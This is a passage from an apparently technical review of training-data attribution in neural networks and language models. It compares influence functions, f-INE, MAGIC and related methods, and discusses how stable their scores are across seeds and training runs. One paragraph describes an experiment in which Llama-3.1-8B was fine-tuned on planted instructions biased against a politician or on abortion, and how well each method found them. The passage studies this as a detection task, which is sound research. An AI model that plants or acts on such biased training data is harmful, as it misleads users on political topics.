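Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily an observer could tell, from the result of a run, whether an example was in the training data. They start with two harmful examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting the second has a 10% chance of raising it by 1% and otherwise has no effect.

The mean gain is 0.1% in both cases, but the better choice depends on how the engineer plans to retrain. An engineer who will retrain only once and wants a guaranteed gain should delete the first. If the engineer will train 20 models and keep the best, deleting the second is better, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model gets the 1% gain.

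To capture such differences, Panda and colleagues use a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed deletions for each rate of false alarms. They argue, by a version of the central limit theorem, that when training consists of many similar steps, this curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with equal spread. That curve is described by a single number, μ, which is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms detects 26% of deletions at μ = 1 and 91% at μ = 3.

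For normal distributions, μ resembles the comparison of mean and standard deviation that Nguyen and colleagues used to define a trustworthy pair. Because μ measures how reliably an effect shows up rather than its size, a tiny effect can have a high μ if little else varies.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single run with an algorithm called f-INE. At many points in training, f-INE compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the training example, and again with those of a batch that doesn't. This produces two lists of similarities, which f-INE treats as samples from runs with and without the example. To reduce trends within the lists, it subtracts the similarities computed with an auxiliary model.

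When only the data order changed, f-INE selected much more consistent sets of MNIST images than influence functions or TracIn did. Panda and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on data with planted instructions biased against a politician or on abortion. Over three seeds, f-INE's scores had an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) 64% lower than those of LESS, a variant of TracIn. The coefficient becomes very large when a mean is near zero, so a few examples can dominate the average. But f-INE was also better at finding the planted instructions. For the politician, the top fifth of its ranking contained over 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS.

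These results don't show that one run can capture variation in the initial weights. All the samples from a run share the same initial weights, and the auxiliary model adds only one more set. Both models also train on the full data, so the samples "without" the example come from weights the example has influenced. The MNIST comparison varied the data order, and the Llama runs all began from the same pretrained model. If another initialisation led to a minimum of the loss where the example had much more influence, f-INE could not detect it. A direct test would compare f-INE's μ with one measured by retraining from many initialisations.

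### Models that are trained only once

All these methods need repeated training runs, but developers train the largest models only once. They can repeat fine-tuning, which costs much less than pretraining. The ratios for BERT and GPT-2 suggest that a few fine-tuning seeds are enough to measure the effect of large changes to the data. However, the results then cover only the randomness of fine-tuning and don't show what a second pretraining run would have produced.

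Averaging is harder in online reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts. A new seed therefore changes the training data too, and a rollout from one run may have no counterpart in the next to average its score with. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) compares two attribution scores, one based on the direction of gradients and one on their size, over three seeds with identical settings. Only the size-based score beat chance with the first seed, only the direction-based score did with the second, and both did with the third. Generating new outputs from the second seed's model was enough to make the direction-based score's result indistinguishable from chance.

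For a model that has already been trained, researchers can average over small changes to its final weights. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, continue training with added noise and a penalty that keeps the weights close to their trained values. They record the losses on a training example and a test example as the weights change. The influence of the training example is the negative covariance of the two losses, so if they rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss.

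In the constant-fitting example, with no penalty, c fluctuates around 4 with a variance of 1/4. The method then predicts that deleting the 10 changes the loss on a test value of 2 by −2.97, almost the same as the influence function's −3. It doesn't require inverting the Hessian, and Kreer and colleagues report that it matches the best influence functions at predicting retraining results. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes further training the final model, with averaging, to measure its sensitivity to each training example.

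Neither method samples new initial weights or repeats the original training, so the averages describe models close to one finished model. They can't replace an average over seeds for an engineer choosing data for the next run, but they are more relevant to someone investigating the existing model.

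## Fixing the seed and attributing one particular model

An existing model came from one training run, with one set of initial weights and one order of batches. If a researcher repeats that run exactly but leaves out one training example, the change in test loss is the example's effect on this particular model, without noise from the choice of seed. Fixing the seed alone does not make influence functions predict this change accurately, because they estimate something other than the result of retraining.

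### What influence functions approximate

The clearest evidence for this comes from the 2022 study by Bae and colleagues. They trained several networks, deleted one random training example at a time, and retrained from the same initial weights. The influence functions predicted the results poorly. To find out why, Bae and colleagues changed the retraining procedure in steps until it matched what an influence function computes:

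1. Start retraining from the trained weights instead of the initial ones.
2. Penalise movement away from the trained weights, which is what damping does in an influence function.
3. Replace the training labels with the trained model's own predictions. The model then moves only because of the deletion, and not because the original training stopped early.
4. Replace the exact response to the deletion with a straight-line estimate.
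5. Compute that estimate with an approximate method instead of inverting the Hessian exactly.

The first three changes accounted for most of the gap. The procedure after step 3 defines the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which gives the weights that minimise

mismatch with the trained model's predictions − (1/n) × loss on the deleted example + (λ/2) × (distance from the trained weights)²

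The constant-fitting example shows why step 3 matters. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops early, at c = 7. Retraining without the 10 would eventually move c by −5, to 2, but finishing the original training would have moved it by −3, to 4. With no damping, the PBRF moves c only to 6, and the influence function predicts 6.25.

The table gives the Pearson correlation between the influence functions' predictions and three versions of the actual change in test loss, for networks trained on MNIST.

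| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues made only 20 deletions per network, so chance could produce correlations up to about 0.44 in either direction. The correlations with the PBRF are far outside that range. For LeNet, however, the rank correlation was only 0.52, which suggests that a few large effects produced much of the 0.93 correlation.

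These gaps help explain the mismatch that Nguyen and colleagues found, since averaging over models does not close them.

The PBRF is an odd target, however, because no developer trains a model to imitate an earlier model while fitting one example worse. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it as the target for large language models. But an investigator can't use the PBRF to determine whether a model would have made the same prediction if it had been trained without the example.

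Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that influence functions can fail to predict the result of retraining even when training is fully deterministic. They prove that a small change to the data usually leaves a new low point of the loss close to the old one, and that the influence function points towards it, but retraining may end somewhere else. In their experiments with BERT and ResNet models, runs on slightly different data drifted apart, and influence functions became less accurate as training went on. They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and they used this to correct wrong predictions by taking a few steps on influential examples.

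### Differentiating through a whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom, who wrote *MAGIC*, keep retraining as the target but fix the seed, and call the task single-model attribution. They cite the 2023 study as part of their motivation, which they express as a split of the prediction error. Let f be the test loss after training on a changed dataset, and f̂ a method's prediction of it. Over seeds,

mean of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − mean of f)² + variance of f

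The squared difference on the right is the reducible error, which a better method can shrink. The variance is irreducible because it comes from the seed and cannot be predicted from the data. In the earlier example with three seeds, the losses without training example B were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.83. For an unknown seed, the best prediction is their mean, 0.51, with a typical error of 0.23. A method that takes the seed into account could predict the loss for seed 1, 0.30, exactly.

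Their method, also called MAGIC, gives each training example a multiplier of 1 on its loss and calculates how the final test loss would respond to a small change in each multiplier. An algorithm called REPLAY does this by working backwards through the run:

1. Compute the gradient of the test loss at the final weights.
2. Go back one training step and restore the weights and the batch. Combine the gradient with the effect of each example's multiplier on that step, and record the result as the example's contribution.
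3. Update the gradient so that it describes how the final test loss depends on the weights before that step.
4. Repeat until the start of the run, then add up each example's contributions.

In the constant-fitting run, long after c has settled at 4, a test value of 2 gives the test loss a slope of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the 10 contributes 2 × 0.1 × 6/4 = 0.30 in the last step. Each step back multiplies the slope by 0.9, so the earlier contributions are 0.27, 0.243 and so on, and the total approaches 3. Deleting the 10 lowers its multiplier by 1, so the predicted change is −3, the same as the influence function's. In a neural network, REPLAY's prediction and the influence function's can differ greatly, because REPLAY follows the path that training took. It needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

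Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of 1% of the training data and retraining with the same initial weights and data order. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

Scores this high are possible only because the seed is fixed. If the effects of examples are additive, the noise-to-signal ratio on CIFAR-10 rises from 3.43 when half the data is removed to about 87 when 1% is removed. Even a perfect prediction of the mean effect would then correlate at only about 0.11 with single runs from new seeds. MAGIC can also estimate mean effects, but only by averaging its predictions over many seeds, with a separate run for each.

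The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the multipliers must not change the gradient abruptly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training are enough to make the rest smooth, but the data used in those steps receive no scores.

Each test example also needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Explaining 500 predictions would therefore take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by differentiating weighted sums of many test losses at once. With 50 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, its best method reached an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC with all 500 passes.

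MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. In the same experiments, averaged over ten seeds, its LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% of the images removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For a fine-tuned language model with 92 million weights, the LDS stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

### How much of a run the scores can cover

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors that remain when the seed is fixed. They dropped one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the change in test loss with the predictions of methods that follow the training path. Much of the error arose because earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, while most modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight according to past gradients.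 For GPT-2 with a step size of 0.00001, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.48 to 0.84.

MAGIC already differentiates through the actual optimiser, but its estimate is still linear. Deng and colleagues found that the error of such estimates grows with the step size and the number of steps left in the run. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the rank correlation fell from 0.79 with a step size of 0.00001 to 0.09 with a step size of 0.001, even after the correction for AdamW.

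Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran into this problem with language models learning arithmetic. They trained models of 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on web text and four types of arithmetic data: worked examples, single-operation facts, verbal procedures and code traces. They tested the models on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

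Lee and colleagues first applied MAGIC to the full run of the smaller model. The gradient that REPLAY carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, or by a factor of more than 10⁵² over 30,518 steps. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is only about 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the text blocks had no finite score. Capping the gradient made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each LDS was estimated from only 12 retrainings, so the true values could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, but they are unlikely to be close to the 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom found for a small image network.

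Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training from a saved checkpoint for 100 steps and attributed only those steps. In four such windows of the larger model, covering the period when it learned the skill, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. A simple gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint reached at most 0.21. With the smaller model and batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was 0.57–0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also mattered, but they could not separate its effect from that of window length, because smaller batches meant more steps.

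### What carries over to another run

A ranking that is accurate for one run can be useless for another. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used identical text blocks but had a different batch size, optimiser or damping setting. The rank correlations between their scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and those between different seeds from 0.00 to 0.08. Correlations were low even between scores that predicted retraining of their own windows well. The LDS was at least 0.97 for windows with large batches and 0.84 for a window with the Muon optimiser, yet the rankings from these two settings had a correlation of 0.01.

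Patterns by type of data did carry over. When the skill first appeared in the larger model, worked examples and single-operation facts were more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. This shows which types affect the test loss most, but not whether they help on balance. Arithmetic should affect an arithmetic test more than web text does whatever the seed, so the result is also unsurprising.

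To measure the net effect, Lee and colleagues deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks from one type at a time. They then continued training from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, making eight passes over the remaining data with each of three seeds.

| Deleted blocks | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single-operation facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
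| Random blocks | 148 |
| Web text | 163 |

The four arithmetic types ranked the same by the damage from deleting them as by their share of the most helpful blocks. Two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24, so this modestly supports using the scores to compare types. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so a model trained without them may have lacked the format as well as the arithmetic. The gain from deleting web text is hard to interpret because the deletion raised the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 57%. The study covers one artificial task, and most of its window settings used a single seed.

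Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for stable patterns in ordinary pretraining. They analysed 18 training runs from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and PolyPythias, which repeat some of those runs with different seeds. Their score measures how far a training example's update moves the weights towards their final values in that run, without using a test example.

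In the 1.4-billion-weight model, literature was relatively prominent among the most influential texts early in training, and science and computing became more prominent later. At the two sizes with several seeds, 160 million and 410 million weights, each domain's prominence changed over time in broadly similar ways across seeds, except in one 410-million-weight run where training had failed. When Nishida and colleagues varied the data order and the initial weights separately, the data order changed the patterns somewhat more.

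These results concern domains, so they don't show whether individual texts keep their ranks between seeds. Nishida and colleagues also didn't retrain with any data removed. The scores depend heavily on the chosen endpoint. Measuring progress towards the weights at step 30,000 instead of the final step, 143,000, gave rankings with an average correlation of −0.55 with the originals. A pattern that holds across seeds may also not hold at another model size. Late in training, science and computing texts became less common among the least influential texts in models of 410 million weights or more, but more common in the two smallest models.

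### Explaining this model or choosing data for the next

An auditor who wants to know whether a document caused a released model to give a particular answer needs to measure only the document's effect in that model's own training run. The score could be different with another seed, and that wouldn't matter as long as retraining with the same seed confirms it. But an effect confirmed for only one seed gives the developer little reason to expect that deleting the document will prevent the same answer in the next model.

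The auditor's main problem is that MAGIC requires the initial weights, the batches and the optimiser's settings, which usually only the developer has. Wei and colleagues argue that someone with only the final weights can't measure what an example contributed to training, so they propose further training as the standard instead. In their experiments, methods based on gradient products matched this standard well for a small amount of further training, then became less accurate. Influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as gradient products at their best.

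Choosing data for a new run requires findings that transfer from earlier runs, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that rankings of single blocks are unsuitable for this. Larger changes to the data are more promising. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changing the training distribution generally affects small and large models similarly, even when the small model is 175 times smaller, although models 370 times smaller were poor proxies. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that results from small models transfer better when those models are trained with very small step sizes.

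An engineer can also avoid the need for transfer by selecting data while the model trains. At each step, Deng and colleagues scored a random set of candidates by their predicted effect a few steps ahead, and trained only on the best. In all four settings, this matched or beat scoring a complete run and then retraining on the selected data. They attribute the result to errors that build up over a full run, but poor transfer to the second run could also have contributed. In their MNIST experiments, looking 5 steps ahead worked best with a step size of 0.01, and 25 steps ahead with 0.0001.
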